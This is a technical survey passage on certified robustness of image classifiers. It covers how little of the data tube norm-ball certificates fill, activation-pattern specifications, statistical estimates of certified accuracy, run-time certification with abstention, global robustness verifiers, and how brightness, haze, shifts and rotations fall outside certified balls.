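The radius and the size of the sheet cancel out. For a 20-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, π¹⁰ is about 94,000, (√20/2)²⁰ is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, and the ratio of gamma functions is 1/(1,527 × 1,528 × … × 1,536), or about 1.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying these shows that balls covering the entire sheet fill at most about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ of its tube. The limit is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with k = 13 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ with k = 26, so the fraction is tiny in each case, although its value depends heavily on the uncertain dimension of the sheet.

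This is because a ball gets narrower away from its centre. At height h above the sheet, a ball of radius ε covers only a patch of radius √(ε² − h²). The tube extends from the sheet in 3,052 directions, so half of its volume lies above 99.98% of its height, where the patch's radius is about 2% of the ball's. In 20 dimensions, that patch has less than 10⁻³³ of the area the ball covers on the sheet. The grid's balls overlap heavily on the sheet, but that makes up for only a small part of the loss.

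If the sheet's sides have length 1 and the balls have radius 0.5, the grid that covers it has 20¹⁰ balls, or about ten trillion. Certified balls of that size around all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 would fill at most 8 × 10⁻²⁹ of the sheet's tube. Filling the whole tube would take at least 7 × 10¹⁹ times as many balls as the grid has.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell stated the theorem for balls around training pictures because they wanted to explain why adversarial training leaves weaknesses. The proof uses only the number and size of the balls, so it also applies to certified balls around test pictures or any other finite set. It assumes that the surface has a finite area and that ε is no larger than the surface's reach, which is roughly the distance at which the tube starts to overlap itself. The formula for the tube's volume is exact for a flat sheet, apart from some extra volume around the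 edges. A saddle-shaped surface can have a somewhat smaller tube, so the bound is best treated as approximate for curved surfaces.

The theorem also applies only to L2 distance. L-infinity balls are cubes, which don't get narrower away from the centre. If a flat sheet lies parallel to the cube's axes, L-infinity balls that cover the sheet also fill its whole tube. Real photographs don't form such a sheet, since that would mean only 20 of the 3,072 values ever changed, but the example shows that the figure of 10⁻²⁰ can't be carried over to L-infinity certificates.

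### Robust regions that are not balls

A classifier can be right at points that no ball covers. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. An example's Voronoi cell is the set of points closer to it than to any other example. When examples are dense on a surface, these cells are long and thin and extend far from the surface, in the directions that the balls fail to cover.

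The test used two parallel flat squares, a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points between them. Balls of radius 1 around the points covered both squares. By the formula above, these balls fill no more than about 30% of the tube at codimension 10, and under 1% at codimension 500. A network adversarially trained inside the balls still had adversarial examples at distances below 1, and these distances shrank as the codimension grew. The nearest-neighbour classifier, using the same 450 points, made no errors under attack at any codimension. Raising the number of points to 6,498 helped the network, but it still did worse than the nearest-neighbour classifier.

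In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) then let the attacks used in training search whole Voronoi cells. On MNIST, the resulting network kept 76.3% accuracy against L-infinity attacks of size 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a well-known network trained on balls of radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two approaches tied on accuracy averaged over attack sizes. These results come from particular attacks, so they don't prove anything about the cells, but they suggest that balls cover the tube poorly partly because of their shape.

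### The chance that a new picture falls inside an old ball

Nearly all of the volume of the tube around the surface of natural images is close to the tube's outer edge, so a typical point in it is a natural image with faint noise added. An attacker can add whatever noise is useful, so the tube is a sensible set for judging security. Without an attacker, the classifier mostly receives new photographs on or near the surface, and the relevant measure is their distance from photographs that already have certificates.

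In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used exact search to find the L-infinity distance from each image in four datasets to its nearest differently labelled neighbour. They reported the smallest of these distances.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius in attack experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
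| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figures leave out three faulty training examples, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes, had a few similar cases.

These distances are evidence that robustness at the usual radii need not reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. It picks the class whose nearest member is closest, and a change smaller than r cannot bring another class closer than the right one. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual radius. Strictly, this applies only to the measured pictures, and future ones could lie closer together.

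Coverage depends on the distance between pictures of the same class. Geng, Le and colleagues measured this distance for every pair of MNIST pictures showing the same digit in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022). For each digit, even the two closest pictures were much more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius used for MNIST in the 2021 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Certified balls of that radius around all the training pictures would therefore have contained none of the test pictures. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), repeated the count with a radius of 0.2 and again found no test pictures inside the balls.

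Coverage probably looks worse on MNIST than it would on some other datasets. Its digits are nearly pure black and white, so moving a pen stroke by one pixel can change a value by almost 1. But photographs are rarely close in L-infinity distance either, because every value has to be close. If each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values independently had a 99% chance of being within 8/255 of the value in another picture, all of them would be that close about once in 26 trillion tries. Neighbouring values in real photographs are far from independent, which raises the odds, and near-duplicate photographs do exist. Still, a new photograph of a different cat has practically no chance of falling inside the certified ball around an existing cat photograph.

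With enough certified pictures, nearly every new picture would lie close to one of them, and a theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough. If the input cube is divided into N cells no wider than δ, two pictures in the same cell are at most δ apart in L-infinity distance. If a share p of all pictures falls in a cell, n independently drawn pictures all miss that cell with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next picture falls in a cell that all n missed is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over the cells, which is at most N/(2.718n). With n = 37N, this chance is below 1%.

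For CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255, this means 32 cells along each side and about 10⁴⁶²⁵ pictures. If the pictures filled a 20-dimensional box with sides of length 1, the same argument would give about 5 × 10³¹. Real photographs cluster, so fewer would be enough, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. A system can avoid the problem by computing a new certificate for each picture it receives.

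Falling outside the balls does seem to matter. Prach and Lampert trained a Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 until it had certificates at L2 radius 1 for almost all its training pictures, but its certified accuracy was much lower on test pictures at every radius. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were less robust on test pictures farther from the training data, measured by the distance between features the network extracts (*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, 2019). When the researchers slightly changed the contrast or background brightness of MNIST digits, the networks still classified the digits correctly, but small attacks on the altered digits succeeded. Results were similar for networks trained with certificates.

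### Activation patterns in place of balls

Geng and colleagues attribute the coverage problem to "data as specification". A specification states mathematically what a system must do, and a local robustness certificate bases it on a picture and the inputs near it. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples but nothing more general. They propose defining the region of inputs by what happens inside the network instead.

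In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. The activation pattern for the digit 1 lists the units that are on for at least 99% of the training pictures of a 1, and those that are off for at least 99% of them. It ignores all other units. An input follows the pattern if every listed unit is in its listed state. The verifier tries to prove that the network labels every input that follows the pattern, anywhere in the input space, as a 1.

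The proof succeeded for a network with four layers of 256 units. Geng and colleagues found that 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1 (84%) follow the pattern, while none lie inside the balls. One proof therefore covers most unseen pictures of a 1, however far they are from any training picture.

The threshold of 99% is a compromise. At 100%, a unit has to be in the same state for every training picture, so fewer units qualify and the region is larger. It contains 99% of the test pictures of a 1, but also eight pictures of other digits, and the verifier found inputs in it that the network labels differently. At 90%, more units qualify, and the region contains only 11% of the test pictures.

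The 2024 paper enlarges the region more carefully, by dropping units from the pattern one at a time and keeping each change only if the verifier still succeeds. For the digit 0, this cut the pattern from 751 units to 480 and raised its coverage of test pictures from 71.5% to 98.8%. The results for 1 and 4 were similar. The method needed one verifier call per unit, with up to five minutes allowed for each. A randomised version needed only about 30 calls and still covered 93% to 94% of test pictures. The paper also accepts patterns for which the verifier has checked only the inputs within a norm ball, which guarantees less than a proof for the whole region.

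The method has had much less success on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 paper tested seven pictures around which adversarial examples were already known, and combined each pattern with a ball. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the competition's, the verifier proved three of the seven safe, but only against misclassification as one particular other class. The paper points out that a ball ten times as wide has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume, but the proof applies only to the part of the ball that follows the pattern. Verification is not currently feasible for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network. Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns for its last layers, and each pattern covered about 40% of its class's training pictures. The patterns rejected every adversarial example the team tried, which is encouraging but does not prove that they would reject others.

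Patterns also have the weakness that it is harder to tell what their regions contain. A ball contains only slightly altered copies of one picture, but a pattern's region depends on the network and may include static or scribbles that happen to switch the same units on and off. If it does, the proof guarantees that the network will classify those images as a 1 too.

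## What certificates say about inputs outside the test set

A certificate for one picture guarantees nothing outside its ball, and nearly every new photograph falls outside the balls around those already certified. Researchers can still learn something about new photographs in three ways. First, they can treat the test set as a sample and estimate how often the classifier will be both correct and certified. Second, they can have the system compute a certificate for each picture it receives. Third, they can look for a single proof that covers every pair of nearby inputs in a domain.

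### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a network's designer usually wants to know about all the relevant balls. Nobody has a formal description of these balls, so researchers check the ones around a test set and use the result as an estimate. The estimate guarantees nothing about any particular unseen ball, but we can calculate how accurate it is on average.

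Suppose that the test pictures are independent draws from some distribution, and that future pictures will come from the same one. Certified accuracy then works like an opinion poll. If a share p of n test pictures is correct and certified, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 pictures. For the 41.2% that Hu and colleagues reported, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.412 × 0.588 / 50,000), or 0.43 percentage points, so about 40.8% to 41.6% of future pictures would be classified correctly and certified at that radius. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so the small share of the input cube that the balls fill doesn't affect the margin. With 1,000 pictures, the most that smoothing studies usually test, the same score would have a margin of 3.1 points.

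This margin accounts only for chance in which pictures were sampled for the test set. Suppose 1% of the pictures a classifier receives after deployment show fog, and the test set had none. If we know nothing about how the classifier handles fog, it could be correct and certified on none of those pictures, all of them, or any share in between. The share of all pictures on which it is correct and certified could then be anywhere from 40.8% to 41.8%, even before sampling error. The foggy pictures therefore add about as much uncertainty as the whole sampling margin.

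If one picture in ten shows fog, the classifier could be correct and certified on anywhere from 37.1% to 47.1% of all pictures. If it is correct and certified on 20% of the foggy pictures, the overall share is 39.1%, well outside the original interval. Testing more clear-weather pictures would narrow the margin of 0.4 points but would not reduce the uncertainty due to fog.

One response is to state the assumed distribution of inputs explicitly. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines global robustness as a probability over such a distribution. It rejects a uniform distribution over the whole input space, because most of that space is meaningless, and proposes a probabilistic program that takes a class and makes a series of random choices to produce a picture of it. A standard inequality shows that about 18,400 draws are enough to estimate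 this probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. The estimate still depends on the assumed distribution, so if the program never produces foggy images, the estimate doesn't apply to them.

The method also counts a picture as robust if random changes within the ball around it alter the classifier's answer less often than a chosen threshold. This is much weaker than a certificate, because an attacker searches for the rare changes that random sampling misses.

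Estimating certified accuracy requires checking every ball in the sample, which can take many hours with complete search. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, BaVerLy, saves time by checking several balls together. It follows each ball separately through the network's first layers, merges balls that the network processes similarly, and attempts one proof for the merged set. If the proof fails, it removes a ball that may not be robust and continues with the rest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking balls one by one, and it reduced the average total time from 13 hours to 5. Merging the balls in the input space didn't work, because a region that contains two different photographs also contains many inputs that resemble neither.

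### Variation between training runs

The margin of 0.4 points applies to one trained network. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's initial weights. The same training program with a new seed produces another network, whose certified accuracy may be quite different.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether a network with high certified robustness on some pictures would also have it on others. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and ten more to detect frost in pictures of the Martian surface. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars pictures. They then ran a leading complete verifier for up to five minutes on each of 100 test pictures per network, at several L-infinity radii. Finally, they split the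 100 pictures into halves and correlated the networks' scores on the two.

| Pictures | L-infinity radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
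| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

On MNIST, the networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Accuracy varied less than certification partly because training stopped at a fixed accuracy. The differences in certification are real, though, since the MNIST networks that did well on one half of the pictures almost always did well on the other. The evidence is less clear for Mars frost, where the correlation between halves was 0.31. With only ten networks, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

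The MNIST spread between seeds looks less extreme when expressed as a radius. The mean share certified drops by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 between the networks' typical certified radii, which is a quarter of one brightness level. The spread would have to be much smaller at a radius where the mean was near 0% or 100%.

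Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues. None gave confidence intervals, and their largest reported gains ranged from 2 to 9.85 points. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because they used ordinary training and most of the surveyed papers train networks specifically for certification. Repeating certified training with several seeds would show whether its results vary much less. Variation between seeds doesn't make an individual certificate less valid, but anyone who retrains a network has to certify it again.

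### Certifying each picture as it arrives

A system that certifies images as it receives them doesn't need to assume anything about where they come from. The theorems behind Lipschitz and smoothing certificates apply at every input, so a foggy photograph gets a valid certificate whenever the classifier scores its top class far enough above the runner-up. The certified ball is centred on the photograph itself, so the photograph doesn't need to lie inside a ball certified earlier.

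A certificate also works if someone has already altered the picture. Suppose an attacker moves a photograph x by a distance of 0.1 and the system receives only the altered version, x′. If x′ has a certified radius of at least 0.1, then x lies inside the certified ball, and the classifier would have given it the same label. This reasoning doesn't require access to x, but it does require assuming a limit on how far the attacker moved it.

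The attacker may still be able to prevent certification, because moving a picture by a distance d can reduce the radius of its Lipschitz certificate by up to d. For example, the original picture needs a radius of 0.2 to guarantee a radius of 0.1 after it is moved by 0.1.

The methods differ greatly in running time. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, timed several of them on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Their own Lipschitz method took 0.4 seconds. Its constant L depends only on the network's weights, so it needs to be computed only once, after training. A method that recalculates a local Lipschitz bound for each picture took 5.8 seconds, and randomized smoothing took 36,846 seconds, more than ten hours.

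Smoothing took 3.7 seconds per picture on the graphics card used. A camera recording 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so smoothing was over 100 times too slow. Using fewer noisy copies would save time but lower the largest radius it could certify. Interval bound propagation is fast enough, because it takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their half-widths. Complete search is too slow, as it can take minutes per picture.

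Smoothing's small error rate also adds up at run time. A system that certifies a million pictures with a permitted error rate of 0.001 will, on average, overstate the winner's share of the vote for up to a thousand of them. Lowering the error rate takes only modestly more noisy copies, although Hu and colleagues argue that the increase is significant. If all the copies agree, cutting the permitted rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for the same radius, so speed is a more serious drawback than the error rate.

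A run-time system also needs a rule for pictures it can't certify. Leino and colleagues add an extra output to the network, meaning "abstain". Let y_j be the top class's score, and let K_i limit how fast the score of class i can change. The abstain output is

y_abstain = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε).

The abstain output is the score the top class needs now to stay ahead after the worst possible change of size ε. If it is higher than y_j, the system abstains. Suppose "cat" scores 1.5, "dog" scores 1.1, every other class is far behind, and both constants are 1. At ε = 0.1 the abstain output is 1.3, so the system answers "cat". At ε = 0.25 it is 1.6, so the system abstains. Because abstaining is never the correct label in the training data, ordinary training of the extended network favors large leads and small constants.

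A test set shows how many certified answers are correct, but a deployed system doesn't have the true labels. On ImageNet at radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt model is correct on 57.0% of test pictures and both correct and certified on 41.2%. If it answered only when certified, it would withhold a correct answer on the remaining 15.8% of test pictures. The published scores don't include how many of the 43.0% it gets wrong are also certified. The share of its answers that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 49%, if all of them are, to 100%, if none are. Someone with a labelled test set could measure this share, but a certificate for a single new picture doesn't show whether the model's label is right.

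### Requiring robustness everywhere

The obvious definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same label, and only a constant classifier can satisfy it. Suppose ε is 36/255 and a picture of a cat is an L2 distance of 10 from a picture of a truck. The straight line between them stays inside the input cube and can be divided into 71 equal steps, each shorter than ε. The definition doesn't allow the label to change at any step, so the cat and the truck must have the same label. The same argument works for any two pictures.

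*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a classifier can avoid this only in artificial cases. In its example, two classes have equal scores across a strip of inputs, and either label counts as acceptable there.

The argument depends on every picture along the line being a valid input. If the domain contained only real photographs, a classifier might be robust on all of them and still tell cats from trucks, because of the gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. But a verifier would then need a mathematical description of which pictures are real photographs.

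Leino and colleagues repair the definition by letting the classifier abstain between classes. Their condition is

for all x₁, x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε: f(x₁) = f(x₂), or at least one of them is "abstain".

A run-time system satisfies this condition if it answers only when it can certify a radius of ε/2. Suppose it answers at two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are at most ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so it lies in both certified balls. It must therefore have the same label as x₁ and the same label as x₂, so the two inputs share a label. This argument applies to every such pair in the cube, so the pairs don't need to be checked one by one.

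A classifier that always abstains also meets the condition, so the guarantee is useful only if the classifier answers often enough on pictures that matter. Ideally, it would abstain only on inputs that don't look like anything in particular. Using one Lipschitz constant for the whole space need not, in principle, reduce the number of pictures certified. Leino and colleagues proved that if local Lipschitz bounds can certify a finite set of pictures, some classifier gives them the same labels and certifies all of them with a single global bound. That classifier's lead at each point grows with the distance to the nearest boundary between Voronoi cells with different labels.

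Training may not find such a classifier. On CIFAR-10, their network had a global bound of 15.8 on how fast its output could change. A search for the steepest change anywhere found a rate of 11.0, but the average rate around test images was 3.7, so tighter local bounds might have certified more images.

### Using confidence instead of abstention

Another repair uses the network's confidence, which is calculated by converting its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. The asymmetric condition requires that if the network's confidence at an input is above a threshold τ, every input within ε of it gets the same label. The symmetric condition requires matching labels only when the confidence is above τ at both inputs.

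Suppose a network has one input x and two classes, A with score x and B with score 0. It labels inputs above 1.1 as A and inputs below −1.1 as B, each with more than 75% confidence. These two groups are at least 2.2 apart, so the symmetric condition holds at ε = 1.5. The asymmetric condition fails because the network confidently labels 1.2 as A but labels −0.3, exactly 1.5 away, as B with 57% confidence. That B label does no harm if the system passes all its low-confidence answers to a person. The symmetric condition is Leino's condition for a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is at or below τ.

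A proof can also be vacuous, because both conditions hold automatically if no input in the domain reaches the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues found inputs that reach the threshold for all their benchmarks except ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, so the proofs for that network may be vacuous.

### How large a network the verifiers can handle

Proving a confidence-based condition for an existing network is harder than proving local robustness, because both inputs can vary. The verifier has to analyze two runs of the network together, since bounding each run separately over the whole domain would lose the information that the inputs are close together.

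Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, released in June 2026, keeps this information with zonotopes, which describe a set of points as a centre plus adjustable steps in fixed directions. For an input value between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, it writes the two copies as

0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term a moves both copies across the domain together, while b and c let them differ by at most 0.1. TwoSafe passes both copies and their difference through the network, layer by layer. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a, b or c and tries again.

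Earlier work had verified this property for networks of up to 15 ReLU units. TwoSafe verified it for a network with 500 units and 561 inputs that uses sensor readings to recognise activities such as walking. It proved in 11 seconds that, across the whole input domain, any two inputs that differ by at most 1/200 of each sensor's range get the same label if the network classifies both with more than 90% confidence. At a threshold of 60%, TwoSafe found a counterexample. The network was trained with a penalty that tends to make verification easier, and none of the networks in the study classified images.

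In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (August 2026), Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues tested their tool, SABRE, on image networks. SABRE tries to prove that one chosen output changes by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. This bounds a score, not the label, but if it held for every score, an input whose top score leads by more than 2δ would keep its label under any change of size ε or less. When its bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem by whether a ReLU receives a larger value from the first input or the second, and it usually doesn't need to settle whether the ReLU is on or off.

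| Network | Size | Domain of the proof | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition, 561 inputs | 500 ReLU units | Whole input domain | Proved at some settings | Athavale and colleagues |
| Particle classification, 16 inputs | 80 ReLU units | Whole input domain | Proved at some settings | Athavale and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 300 ReLU units | Narrow ranges for three inputs | Proved at some settings, possibly empty | Athavale and colleagues |
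| MNIST | 9,518 neurons | Box around one picture | 50 of 156 problems solved | Fukuda and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 neurons | Box around one picture | 33 of 158 problems solved | Fukuda and colleagues |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 neurons | Box around one picture | 42 of 117 problems solved | Fukuda and colleagues |

Fukuda and colleagues' counts include problems that an existing method, RaVeN, solved before SABRE did any splitting. Across all their benchmarks, the two methods together solved 319 of 817 problems, 204 of them only after splitting. SABRE's way of splitting wasn't always the best. On CIFAR-10 it solved 23 problems that RaVeN could not, but splitting on individual ReLUs solved up to 31.

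For the image networks, "global" robustness covers only a box around one chosen picture, slightly wider than an ordinary certified ball. Within the box, each input value differs from the picture's by at most 12/256, and the pairs being compared differ by at most 3/256. On CIFAR-10, the largest of these boxes fills no more than 10⁻³¹⁵⁸ of the input cube. Neither tool has proved robustness over the whole input cube for an image classifier.

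Lipschitz networks can have this property at far larger sizes because they are designed to have a known Lipschitz bound. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model would satisfy Leino's condition over the entire cube if it abstained whenever its certified radius was below ε/2.

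## How norm balls compare with changes that occur in the world

If a cloud passes while someone is photographing a cat, the next photograph is slightly darker, but a classifier should still label it "cat". A certificate for the earlier photograph guarantees that label only if the darker one lies inside the certified ball. This darkening is an example of natural variation, which means any change in the world or the camera, such as lighting, viewpoint, weather or blur. We can calculate how much natural variation fits inside a ball, and it is often too little for a person to see.

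### Light and haze

Raising every value in an image by one brightness level moves the image an L2 distance of √d/255, where d is the number of values. For CIFAR-10 this distance is 0.217, which exceeds the usual radius of 36/255, or 0.141. For a typical ImageNet image, with 150,528 values, it is 1.52, which exceeds 1, the largest radius for which Hu and colleagues reported ImageNet results.

L-infinity balls leave more room for uniform brightening, since a radius of 8/255 lets every pixel rise by eight levels. Ordinary exposure changes are larger, though. Many cameras adjust exposure in thirds of a stop, and one step up lets in 26% more light. Image files store brightness on a compressed scale, so this step raises each pixel value by about 11%, and a mid-grey of 128 rises 14 levels to 142. The same step moves a typical CIFAR-10 picture an L2 distance of about 3.3, which is 23 times the usual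 L2 radius.

Thin haze mixes a little pale grey into every pixel. At 1% haze with a grey value of 0.8, a black pixel rises by two levels and a typical CIFAR-10 picture moves about 0.23 in L2 distance. At 4% haze, a black pixel rises by just over eight levels, so any picture with a black pixel also leaves the L-infinity ball.

The certificate doesn't apply to a picture outside the ball, but the classifier may still label it correctly. Most classifiers would still correctly label a picture made one level brighter, and even deliberate attacks from outside the ball often fail. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a Lipschitz network that is correct and certified on 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The network was still correct on 68.8% under attacks that could change every value by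 up to 2/255, and so move a picture an L2 distance of up to 0.43. Its accuracy fell to 21.0% under attacks of up to 8/255, where the distance can reach 1.74.

### Shifts and rotations

A camera that moves slightly sideways shifts the whole picture. *E-LPIPS* (2019), a paper on measuring visual similarity, gives a one-pixel shift as the classic example of a change that people cannot see but that can produce a large L2 distance. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) argues that an ideal distance between pictures would stay close to zero under such shifts.

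Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10-sized picture is dark and the right half is lighter by 0.5. Shifting the picture one pixel sideways changes a single column of 32 pixels. Each of the column's 96 values changes by 0.5, so the L-infinity distance is 0.5 and the L2 distance is 0.5 × √96, or about 4.9.

Real photographs have many fainter edges, but a one-pixel shift produces a similar total change. If an image has d values with standard deviation s, and neighbouring pixels have correlation ρ, the shift moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about s · √(2d(1 − ρ)). For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that distance is about 4.4 if s = 0.25 and ρ = 0.95.

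Rotating the two-tone picture by one degree about its centre moves the edge by up to 0.27 pixels, with the largest shifts at the top and bottom. The L2 distance between the original and rotated pictures is 0.79, and the largest change to any value is 0.135, or about 34 levels.

| Change to a CIFAR-10-sized picture | Most that fits in an L2 ball of radius 36/255 | Most that fits in an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 |
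|---|---|---|
| Even brightening | 0.65 levels | 8 levels |
| Haze with a grey value of 0.8 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Sideways shift of the two-tone picture | 0.03 pixels | 0.06 pixels |
| Rotation of the two-tone picture | 0.18 degrees | 0.23 degrees |

Distances measured on real photographs are larger still. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) compared two 32 by 32 pixel photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, with slightly rotated and shifted versions of the same photographs. In both pairs, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 (112 times the usual radius), and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

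In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) rotated, scaled and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. None of the altered copies lay within the norm balls that researchers normally use. Their attacks on classifiers allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. A person would notice many of these changes but would still recognise the object.

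Classifiers sometimes fail on rotated pictures. One network labelled a rotated dog a cat and a rotated horse a truck. Rowe and colleagues tried 300 combinations of rotation and shift on each CIFAR-10 picture and counted a network as correct only if it was right on all of them. An ordinary network scored 25.9%. A network adversarially trained against L-infinity changes scored 15.5%, and a second one, trained with more weight on robustness, scored 18.5%. Training on rotated and shifted pictures raised the score to 82.3%, but that network was wrong on every picture when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 (about 8/255). None of these networks had certificates, but the results are good evidence that robustness inside a norm ball and robustness to rotation are largely separate. One network trained on both kinds of change did reasonably well on both, scoring 77.9% under rotation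 and shift and 48.5% under pixel attacks.

### What the balls contain instead

Nearly all of a norm ball consists of changes that no real scene would produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If natural changes can move the image in about 20 independent directions, those directions account on average for 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of the squared distance to a random point in an L2 ball around it. The rest is fine noise unrelated to the image's content.

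Sensor noise is the natural change that most resembles a typical point in the ball, because both look like speckle. But the usual L2 radius allows only a little of this noise. Noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of about 0.217, the same distance as brightening every value by one level.

There is nevertheless a mathematical link between small balls and much larger noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat. If it gets a share μ of noisy copies of a picture wrong, the distance from the picture to the nearest error is

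distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is the same arithmetic as in the certified radius for randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture lie about 5.54 from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of them wrong, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, so it moves only slightly towards the boundary.

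Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that several came close to this formula. They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A classifier must therefore make very few mistakes in noise to be robust in small balls around noisy pictures. The theorem covers Gaussian noise, so it gives no reason to expect robustness in small balls to help with fog or rotation.

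### Tests on corrupted pictures

Experiments are needed to tell whether norm-ball training helps with natural variation. The most common test is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. ImageNet-C and MNIST-C are similar benchmarks for ImageNet and MNIST.

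In early tests, training for robustness improved accuracy on some kinds of image change and reduced it on others. Networks for randomized smoothing are usually trained on noisy pictures, and Ford's team trained an ImageNet network this way. Averaged over the five strengths, it scored 67.5% on pictures with Gaussian noise, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary network. It also did better on JPEG compression (63.6% against 56.2%), but worse on fog (54.0% against 60.0%) and low contrast (39.0% against 45.2%). The two networks scored almost the same when brightness changed. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with noise and especially with blur, but at the strongest reduction in contrast the adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

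*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) collected dozens of adversarially trained networks. Those that were more robust in norm balls also tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, and the gains were clearest for networks trained against L2 changes. This is encouraging, but CIFAR-10-C accuracy is averaged over 15 corruptions, so it can rise even if accuracy in fog falls.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) published the first benchmark of certified defences on corrupted images in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They computed new smoothing certificates around the corrupted images and averaged the certified radii, counting each misclassified image as zero. A lower average can therefore come from more errors, smaller radii or both.

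| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, noise training | CIFAR-10, FourierMix | ImageNet, noise training | ImageNet, FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
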